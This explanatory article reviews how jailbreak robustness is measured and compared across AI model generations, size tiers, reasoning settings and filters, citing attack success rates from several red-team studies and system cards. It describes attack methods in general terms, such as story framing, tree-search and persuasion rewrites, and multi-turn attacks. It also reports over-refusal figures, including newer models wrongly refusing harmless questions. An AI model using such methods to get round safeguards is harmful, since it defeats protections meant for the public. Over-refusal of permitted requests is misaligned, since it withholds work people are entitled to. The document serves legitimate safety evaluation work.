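# Jailbreak robustness across model generations, size tiers and reasoning variants

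## What differs between the models a company sells

Jailbreak robustness is how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps refusing harmful requests when someone tries to get around the refusal. Developers commonly test for it before releasing a model, but they rarely sell just one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each offer several models at once, which differ in age, price and whether they reason at length before answering. Readers of a safety result for one model therefore have to ask whether it also holds for the others.

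### Refusal and jailbreaks

A model refuses a request when it withholds the harmful content asked for, even if it still offers general safety information. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give content it would refuse if asked directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the GPT-5 models, defines jailbreaks in much the same way, as "adversarial prompts that purposely try to circumvent model refusals".

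One test in that document illustrates the idea with harmless content. A standing instruction tells the model never to write "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and a user who does not meet the condition tries to make the model write it anyway. Suppose the model refuses the plain request but writes the phrase when the user makes the request part of a story. The user has then got round the refusal without changing the forbidden content. OpenAI runs this test to check whether a model ranks standing instructions above a user's, but a jailbreak works the same way, with dangerous content instead of a harmless phrase.

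A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of it, which gives it no settled habit of refusing requests. The developer adds that habit afterwards, partly by training the model on example conversations in which it declines harmful requests. The developer also uses preference training, in which people or another model compare replies and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. Training can also use written policies. For example, OpenAI's document on the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini describes "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model to reason explicitly through safety rules before it answers. With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed the target of the training. Earlier models had learned either to help fully or to refuse outright, which OpenAI judged could make them brittle when a user hid the purpose of a request. OpenAI replaced this approach with "safe-completions",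 which rewards the most helpful reply whose content stays within the policy.

All of this training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Refusal that comes from the weights is called trained refusal. A company can also add a filter, a separate system that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. An attacker whose request fails may not be able to tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it.

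Two models with similar names can differ in their weights (a new generation), size (a larger or smaller tier), reasoning setting, and filters.

### Generations and tiers

A generation is a numbered release, including point releases, and a new number normally means new weights. OpenAI went through eleven numbers between GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, going by the names in *Models*, its catalogue for developers, and in its later releases. The number does not show how much changed, since a developer can train a model from scratch or train an existing one further. In either case it will often revise the safety training too, so a new generation tends to be both more capable and trained differently to refuse.

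A tier is one of several models of the same generation that differ in size, price or the computing power they use. Ranked by their makers' own descriptions, the tiers run like this:

| Line-up | Top tier | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano | |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | |
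| OpenAI, GPT-6 series, newest of each tier | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Luna |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |

OpenAI adopted its present naming in June 2026. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family*, the number gives the generation, and Sol, Terra and Luna give the capability tier. In OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol was the flagship, Terra the balanced model for everyday work, and Luna the fast and affordable one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* later put a new tier, Astra, at the top and described GPT-6.1 Sol as coming near it at a lower cost. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra was the model for "your hardest projects" and Sol the one for everyday work. Sol has therefore dropped a rank, so comparing Sol models across these releases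 can mean comparing different ranks.

Version numbers also differ between a company's tiers. The newest models in the GPT-6 series have three different numbers because OpenAI updates the tiers at different times. Fable is Anthropic's top tier open to the general public, but it has a lower number than the models beneath it. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its *Release notes* date Sonnet 5.5 to September 28 and Haiku 5.5 to October 7. The *Models overview* now lists Fable 5.2 for the most demanding reasoning, Opus 5.5 for long-running coding and office work, Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of speed and intelligence, and Haiku 5.5 for high-volume jobs such as sorting and extracting text.

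Companies sometimes say that their lower-tier models are smaller. OpenAI calls its mini and nano models smaller, and Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes Fable as larger than models such as Opus. The names of OpenAI's two downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, give the approximate number of weights in billions. OpenAI describes Sol, Terra and Luna in terms of capability, speed and cost, so it is likely, but only an inference, that the cheaper ones are smaller.

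Price is a poor guide to a model's size. Companies charge by the token (a word or part of one), and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives the preview price of GPT-5.6 Sol as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists the same model at $4 and $20, and its GPT-6 successors in the Sol tier at half that. The first price cut came without a change of name and gives no reason to think the model's size changed.

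A medium-sized model from a new generation can also match a large model from the previous one. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Terra, a middle tier, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. A buyer can therefore get roughly the same ability from either model, but has no reason to assume that the two resist attack equally well.

### Three kinds of reasoning variant

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, usually where the user cannot see it. A reasoning mode is a setting in which a model does this, and reasoning effort is the setting for how much it reasons. (In OpenAI's programming interface, "reasoning mode" instead means a switch between the standard and pro versions.) OpenAI's effort values range from "none", which turns reasoning off, to "max", though each model accepts only some of them. Even at a fixed effort, a model reasons less on tasks that are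 simple for it, so two attacks on the same model may trigger different amounts of reasoning.

"Reasoning variant" is a loose label, because companies have made such variants in three ways.

Some reasoning variants are separately trained models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, while the company's catalogue lists GPT-4.1 as its "smartest non-reasoning model". The first GPT-5 release kept this split, with a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI presented as the successors to GPT-4o and o3 respectively. Because gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking have different weights, any difference in their robustness could come from the training rather than from the act of reasoning.

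In other cases reasoning is a setting on a single model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* tells customers to replace GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 at effort "none", and to replace o3 with the same model at medium or high effort. This arrangement is the most useful for researchers because the reasoning changes while the weights stay the same. It is becoming rarer among the strongest models, where outside testers can turn reasoning up or down but can no longer compare it with none. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models reject "none", although GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it. At Anthropic, thinking is always on in Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, while Sonnet 5.5 lets developers turn off its up-front thinking but not all of its thinking.

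The remaining kind is the pro variant, OpenAI's name for a version of a model that uses more computation to think longer. The GPT-5 version was gpt-5-thinking with extra computation running in parallel as it answered. Since GPT-5.6, customers have been able to set pro mode separately from effort, so a model can run in pro mode at low effort or in standard mode at high effort. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on the GPT-5 pro version because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". That is a reasonable guess about a model with the same underlying training, but it assumes that extra computation has little effect on how often an attack works, and a buyer would want to know whether that is true.

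### Filters around the model

The clearest case of products that differ only in their safeguards is Anthropic's Mythos class, which consists of two versions of one underlying model. Claude Mythos goes to trusted organisations that do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work, and Claude Fable, which has additional safeguards, goes to everyone else. If an attack succeeds on Mythos but fails on Fable, the weights are unlikely to be the reason.

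A safeguard can also change which model replies. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, answer queries on some topics. A tester who sent Fable 5 a request on one of those topics could have been measuring how well Opus 4.8 refuses.

Safeguards can also differ between tiers of one generation. According to Pulse 2.0, the protections on the GPT-5.6 preview included refusals by the model, checks that ran while it was generating a reply, and account reviews. OpenAI adapted these protections to each model's capabilities, so a comparison of Sol with Luna, two GPT-5.6 models from the same month, may involve different filters as well as different models.

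### Comparing two product names

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and credits new safety training techniques. Astra also belongs to a later generation than Sol, and to a tier that did not exist when Sol came out. The claim may be all a customer needs to decide whether to upgrade. It is much less useful for working out whether GPT-6 Luna is also more robust, or whether the same safety training would have helped the older model as much.

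Comparing models in the same size tier does not always give a fair measure of progress between generations. OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking-nano as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, and both are the smallest models of their generation, but only the newer one reasons.

Sometimes a single name covers more than one model. When GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT, a router sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model, and mini versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. MacRumors (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol made for ChatGPT's Chat tab, so results from the app and the API may not describe the same model.

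The model behind a name can also change over time. OpenAI has sold three dated versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, under one name. Anthropic has offered "-latest" names that automatically switch to the newest version, and has advised customers who need consistent behaviour to use the dated names. If a researcher records only "GPT-4o", later readers won't know which version was tested, and they may have no way to find out once the model is shut down. OpenAI has set December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3, for example.

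An ideal comparison would change only one of four things: generation, size, reasoning or safeguards. Comparing GPT-5.4 at two levels of effort comes close to that for reasoning, and comparing Mythos with Fable comes close for safeguards. No comparison this close exists for generation or size among the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, because a company that trains a new or smaller model also retrains its refusals. Most of the published evidence still compares named products, and the question is which of these changes affects robustness, and in which direction.

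## How robustness is measured and when two scores can be compared

The usual measure of jailbreak robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that yield harmful content. Calculating it requires a set of harmful requests, one or more attacks to apply to them, and a judge (a person or model) to decide whether each reply is harmful. Changing any of these can change a model's rate, so a gap between two models' published rates may come from differences in how they were tested.

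### Counting attempts and counting requests

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of 100 harmful requests, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over eight requests. The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 2%. The ASR per request, which counts a request as broken if any attempt on it worked, is 8%. The per-request figure is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve, but it grows with the number of attempts per request and means little without that number.

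A simple formula links the chance of success in one attempt to the chance of success in several. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

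With p at 2%, this gives a 2% chance of at least one success in one attempt, 18.3% in 10, 50.7% in 35 and 86.7% in 100.

The trouble is that p varies between requests. A model may refuse one harmful request every time and another only most of the time, and an average of 2% can hide very different patterns. Each row of this table describes 100 requests with the same average rate per attempt:

| Pattern behind an average of 2% | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 35 attempts | 100 attempts |
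|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request gives way 2% of the time | 2% | 18.3% | 50.7% | 86.7% |
| 10 requests give way 20% of the time, 90 never | 2% | 8.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 requests always give way, 98 never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If an attacker repeats a fixed attack, the formula applied to an average rate gives an upper limit. The formula can give too low a figure if the attacker rewrites the attack after reading each refusal, because it doesn't account for the tenth try being more likely to succeed than the first. The reliable way to measure how often an attack succeeds within 100 attempts is to make 100 attempts on each request.

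Gray Swan, a security company, publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives a per-attempt figure for 54 models. For attacks that seek help with chemical weapons, the chance that one attempt succeeds is listed as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, the chances of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 76% and 99.7%. The choice between these models therefore matters much less against attackers who keep trying than against those who stop after one attempt. Testers can also measure the cost of an attack, as FAR.AI did in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

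### Rare successes and small samples

An ASR is an estimate from a sample, and it is unreliable when successes are rare. The textbook margin of error also works badly in these cases. For two successes in 100 attempts, it gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%. For no successes, it gives a margin of zero, which would mean the model was certain to resist every attack.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For an observed rate r in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

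[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The textbook method calculates the margin of error as if the observed rate were the true one. Wilson's method instead gives a range that includes every true rate under which the observed result would not be surprising. For two successes in 100 attempts, that range is 0.6% to 7.0%.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero successes in 100 attempts are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. (The upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 3.7%, because the interval splits its 5% allowance for error between two ends.) At a true rate of 3%, another 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Lowering the limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 attempts without a success.

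Comparing two robust models takes even more data. A tester needs about 2,300 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 1% and 2%. These calculations also assume that every attempt adds new information. A thousand attempts spread over ten requests provide rather little information about harmful requests in general, though they provide a lot about those ten.

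### One prompt, many replies

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. To account for this, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They created 10,329 prompts by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. A judge model scored every reply from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for one that was fully helpful and harmful.

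Angell and colleagues argue that a single reply is too little evidence to rate an attack reliably, so they recorded both the average and the highest score for each prompt. If nine replies score 0 and one scores 1, the average is 0.1 and the highest is 1. The average is suited to measuring typical behaviour, and the highest to measuring what an attacker who keeps trying can get.

Replies to one prompt can differ in this way even without a jailbreak. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature (how much chance enters into the choice of words). A judge sorted the replies into refusal, partial help and compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received mixed verdicts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the verdict from the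 full set 92.5% of the time.

Much of this variation came from requests where the right answer is unclear. Copyright requests were by far the least stable group, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. The four models are also much smaller than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so the percentages may not apply to those larger models. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, between 5% and 12% of requests still drew mixed verdicts. Larsen attributes this partly to small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations and partly to inconsistency in the judge.

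Sample size also limited which differences this study could detect. The share of requests with mixed verdicts was 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B (Wilson interval 16.0% to 21.1%) and 27.3% for Llama 3.1 8B (24.4% to 30.3%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen 3 8B's 27.7% is indistinguishable from Llama's figure. Consistency is not the same as robustness, since Gemma was the most consistent of the four models but refused least often.

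### What makes two scores incomparable

Larger samples do not help if the two tests measured different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. If more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, that would not show the new drug is better, however many patients took part. The paper argues that comparisons of ASRs often have this flaw, and that a fair comparison requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing and that each test measure its quantity accurately.

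The first condition often fails because studies count replies differently. Some collect one reply per prompt, while others collect many and keep the most harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues tried both on 100 harmful prompts while changing the temperature. The average one-reply ASR stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. The average did not reflect this change, which matters to anyone who can try again. A prompt that works one time in five will probably fail on a single attempt but is very likely to work at least once in twenty.

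Two tests can share a name and still use different attacks. HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests, and its original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to them. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the same kind of requests to models directly and grades the replies with a different judge, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page explains. A model's HELM score therefore measures whether it refuses plain requests, not jailbreak robustness, and comparing it with a score from the original HarmBench would make almost any model look improved.

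Scores are also hard to compare when both models face the same attack but it was developed on only one of them. Among the 20 models that Angell and colleagues tested, attacks transferred better when they were strong against the original model and when the two models represented text internally in similar ways. If a tester collects jailbreaks that worked on last year's model and runs them on this year's, the new model will probably score better, partly because the tester chose attacks that beat the old one. The developer may also have trained the new model on those attacks. The better score therefore doesn't measure how the new model would hold up against an attacker who started from scratch with it. A fairer test would give the attacker the same time and number of queries on each model.

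*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared automated judges on two datasets and found that the choice of judge can materially affect conclusions about jailbreak success. Angell and colleagues saw weaker judges often mistakenly count a reply as harmful because it wasn't a refusal, even if it was vague or useless. Two of the better judges in the comparison break the decision into parts. StrongREJECT, for example, first checks whether the model refused and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. Another remedy is a vote, such as the four-out-of-five rule in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026).

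Small judging errors distort scores most when true success rates are low. If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, a model with a true ASR of 1% would score about 3.9%, and one with a true ASR of 2% would score about 4.7%. The second model is twice as vulnerable, but its score is only about a fifth higher. Using the same judge for both models helps, but it won't cancel the error if the models write differently. For instance, OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages partial answers within the policy, and a judge that counts every non-refusal as harmful would probably penalise a model trained this way more than one that refuses outright.

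The scoring scale can change the result even when the replies are the same. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, ran 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks succeeded in 22.6% of attempts under yes-or-no scoring. Weighting the same replies by severity, so that partial leaks also counted, raised the figure to 52.7%. A reader who compared a yes-or-no score from one study with a severity-weighted score from another could mistake the difference in scoring for a halving or doubling of robustness.

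Conversation length can change which model comes out ahead. In a single-turn test the attacker sends one message, and in a multi-turn test the attacker can respond to what the model writes. Cisco's *proprietary problems* reports both for 15 commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost level in single-turn tests, with ASRs of 2.19% and 2.74%. In multi-turn tests the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points, while all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in the longer conversations than in the short ones. No single conversion factor could turn one kind of score into the other. (Cisco sells AI security products and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that wouldn't explain why the models moved in opposite directions.)

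Comparisons also need to account for reasoning settings. In otherwise identical tests by Cisco, the multi-turn ASR of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning on than with it off. A published score for Grok 4.1 Fast is nearly meaningless without that setting. Effort levels raise the same issue for OpenAI's models, particularly when a tester leaves one model at its default and sets another by hand.

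Finally, one test may include a filter that the other lacks. Testers who use a company's own service measure the model together with its filters, while those who download an open-weight model and run it alone measure only trained refusal.

### Refusals and over-refusals

A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless, so over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests, also needs to be measured. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of risks to national security and public safety, describes an ideal safeguard as one that withholds dangerous knowledge from attackers without making the model less useful. Models often over-refuse because a question sounds dangerous, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, the XSTest benchmark pairs such questions with similar ones that are unsafe, so a model can't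 do well just by reacting to alarming words.

If a new model has half the attack success rate (ASR) of the previous generation, its developer may have taught it to recognise attacks better or may have made it more cautious about everything. Testing both models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones helps distinguish these explanations. Scale Labs, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart for this reason.

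The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched the Safety Index on December 1, 2026, in an attempt to combine both sides into one number. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index's five component evaluations. Four draw on public tests: OR-Bench-AA, FORTRESS-AA, Iris Safety-AA and CyberSecEval-AA. The firm built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether refusals survive common attacks. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgment.

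The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. This can hide differences in robustness. Suppose the score were a weighted average in which refusals counted for two-thirds. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score 90, and so would a model that refuses 88% and answers 94%, even though the second complies with harmful requests more than twice as often. The refusal rate, which Artificial Analysis also charts separately, is therefore a better starting point for comparing robustness.

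The index also treats open-weight and proprietary models differently. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It does this to simulate a motivated attacker, who can download an open-weight model and leave out any filter. This is a sensible way to estimate the risk each product poses, but a proprietary model's lead over an open-weight one could come from filters, trained refusal or both. Comparisons among open-weight models are better evidence about trained refusal, although a high score shows resistance only to common techniques, not to an expert who adapts the attack. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

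## Whether newer generations resist better

Published comparisons do not show jailbreak resistance rising steadily from one generation to the next, although developers can train each new model on the attacks that beat the previous one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6. In an independent test of Anthropic's models, however, attacks succeeded about three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. A jailbreak written for one DeepSeek model also worked unchanged on a later one. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kinds of attack testers used.

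### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The attacks started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, fraud and child safety. A separate language model with its refusals removed carried out the attacks. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

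All three models faced two kinds of attack. In tree search, an adaptive attack, the attacker model writes several versions of a request, a scorer rates the target's replies, and the attacker builds on the most promising versions and drops the rest. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewrites the request once to make it sound more acceptable, without feedback from the target.

In the rates below, one complete attack on one request counts as one attempt, so a tree search counts once however many messages it involves. "Answered only" excludes attacks that received an empty reply.

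| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| One-shot persuasion, answered only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Each model faced 15,652 attacks, so chance explains very little of the differences in the bottom row. The drop from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 could have several causes. Franco describes it as a generational improvement, but Fable is also a higher tier than Opus, and Anthropic adds safeguards to it. The ASR tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which is a better test of whether newer models are more robust because the two belong to the same tier and are one point release apart.

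Part of that rise comes from how often the models answered at all. Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of the attacks, while Fable 5.1 replied to 76.4% and Opus 4.8 to 91.0%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so the overall rate is the product of two others:

ASR = share of attacks answered × ASR among answered attacks

For tree search, Franco's figures imply an overall success rate of 5.02% against Fable 5 (51.6% answered × 9.74% success among answers) and 8.75% against Fable 5.1 (72.5% × 12.07%). That is an increase by a factor of about 1.7. Fable 5.1 answered more often, which accounts for a factor of 1.4, and the higher success rate among its answers accounts for the remaining 1.2. For persuasion, the overall rate rose about 18-fold, and answering more often explains only a factor of 1.3. Franco concludes that the tree-search result is largely a difference in refusal rates and that the persuasion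 result is a real loss of robustness.

The overall rate is the better measure of risk, because an attacker who gets an empty reply has failed. The answered-only rate helps explain why one model did better, but the models answered different sets of prompts. Fable 5 may have declined the most blatant attacks and answered the subtler ones, in which case its answered-only rate would make it look weaker than it is. Franco treats empty replies as the model declining to engage, but some may have come from a filter.

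The three models also failed on different subjects. Across both attacks, the ASR for cybersecurity requests was 9.24% on Opus 4.8, 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. The near-zero rates on the Fable models could come from either better training or a filter aimed at that subject. For criminal and economic requests, the rates were 8.2%, 1.7% and 13.5%, in the same order. Fable 5.1's worst result was 45.6%, on requests for help with psychological manipulation, and Fable 5's was 21.7%, on misinformation. A company that uses a model to review code could reasonably rank the three differently from one that uses a model to advise the public.

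### How much the change of attacker explains

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, using a newer and possibly stronger attacker model. Franco gives three reasons to doubt that this change explains the whole rise. First, a stronger attacker should improve every kind of attack by a similar amount, but the rise was far larger for persuasion. Second, a stronger attacker should not make a target safer, but tree search on child-safety requests succeeded in 10.2% of attacks on Fable 5 and only 5.5% on Fable 5.1. Third, the two attackers are similar in size, and both derive from Alibaba's Qwen models.

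The first reason is weaker than it looks. Franco describes the answered-only gap for tree search as "exactly zero", but the study's rates are 9.74% and 12.07%, a gap of 2.33 percentage points. There is also no strong reason to expect a uniform effect, because a better writer could gain much more in persuasion than in search. A one-shot persuasion attack depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single message, while a tree search can recover from a poor first draft.

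The child-safety result is better evidence. It suggests that Anthropic strengthened that area, since a newer attacker would be more likely to hide such an improvement than to create it. It doesn't show how much of the 18-fold rise in persuasion came from the model. The two attackers are similar, so the change of attacker probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Some loss of robustness is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. Franco also defends only the direction of the change, not its exact size. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

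For tree search, Franco also replaced the scorer that guided the attack and decided which replies reached the judges, and this may have favoured Fable 5.1. The judges confirmed 94% of the replies that the new scorer flagged, compared with 60% of those the old scorer flagged on Fable 5. The new scorer was apparently stricter, so it may also have missed more real successes.

Fable 5 had a lower ASR than Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 whether Franco required one judge's vote or all five. When one vote was enough, Fable 5.1 had a slightly lower ASR than Opus 4.8 (9.91% vs. 10.39%), but when all five judges had to agree, its ASR was higher (4.11% vs. 1.37%). Fable 5.1 is clearly worse than Opus 4.8 only when the bar for harm is fairly high.

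### The same prompts on two generations

For an older comparison, 26 professional red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote 726 prompts on illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only counterpart. Four models answered the prompts, and their successors later answered the same ones. Human annotators who didn't know which model had written a reply rated its harmfulness from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), producing 82,256 ratings in all.

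The ASR in this test is per attempt and counts any harm, however mild. The last column shows the share of all ratings that were 3 (moderately harmful) or higher.

| Older model → newer model | ASR, any harm | Ratings of moderate harm or worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
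| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

By the usual measure, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models were easier to attack than their older ones, a kind of change that researchers call alignment drift. However, "extremely harmful" fell from 5.2% of annotators' ratings for GPT-4o to 1.4% for GPT-5, while "mildly harmful" rose from 4.0% to 13.9%. Whether GPT-5 counts as a decline depends on whether a tester cares more about any breach of policy or about the worst replies.

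A change in how the models refuse probably explains much of this. Standard refusals, such as a bare statement that the model can't help, made up 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o and only 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5 usually engaged with the prompt and gave a harmless answer, which is the goal of OpenAI's safe-completion training. A fuller answer is more likely to include something an annotator considers mildly harmful. Claude's standard refusals also fell, from 13% to under 2%, but its rise in ASR is harder to attribute to mild cases because moderate and worse ratings rose too.

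The whole increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came from prompts with images, where the ASR rose from 9% to 27%. On text-only prompts, it fell slightly, from 30% to 26%. GPT-4o had refused most of the image prompts outright, which left little room for improvement on them. Another set of published figures puts GPT-4o's ASR below 7% on both kinds of prompt, which doesn't fit its overall rate of 19%.

The declines for the other two companies do not show much progress either. Pixtral Large is both newer and bigger than Pixtral 12B, so size could have contributed to the decline, and more than half of the attacks on it still succeeded. All four comparisons are also somewhat uncertain because 17 annotators rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. If the second group more readily rated replies as mildly harmful, the newer models would look worse than they are.

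### GPT-6 and its predecessors

The largest reported improvement is OpenAI's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the GPT-6 models with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without its production filters, so the results measure trained refusal. One test used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI gives the share of attacks that each model refused, and subtracting that share from 100% gives these ASRs per attempt:

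| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5% | 94.2% | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| Biology, severe | 87.9% | 89.7% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% | 78.4% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% | 51.7% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0% | 41.0% | 20.2% | 8.5% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but using prompts chosen because they beat older models biases the comparison in favour of newer ones. If two equally robust models each failed against a different 10% of attacks, then on the attacks that beat the first model, its ASR would be 100% and the second model's might be close to zero. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and notes that the older models' low refusal rates are expected, given how it made the prompts.

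Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so GPT-6 Astra could not have scored this well just by recognising attacks from its training. Regardless of selection, the scores show that Astra and GPT-6 Sol refuse most attacks that worked on their predecessors, which matters because attackers reuse old jailbreaks. The scores are weaker evidence of how the two models would handle new attacks designed for GPT-6.

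OpenAI's multi-turn test is the best evidence that GPT-6 is more robust in general and not just against known prompts. Its attackers can adapt to GPT-6, and they differ considerably from the attackers OpenAI used in training. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol both did better than the earlier models. OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Sol in ChatGPT on October 7. That version beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the safety document for the release.

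In a separate test, OpenAI drew biology requests from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use. Not all of them involved a jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of the most severe requests, compared with 0.2% for both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. For dual-use requests, where the same information can serve research or harm, the rate fell from 8.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.0% for GPT-6 Sol and 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of this improvement came with more refusals of harmless questions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of them, GPT-6 Astra 2.2% and GPT-6 Sol 3.6%.

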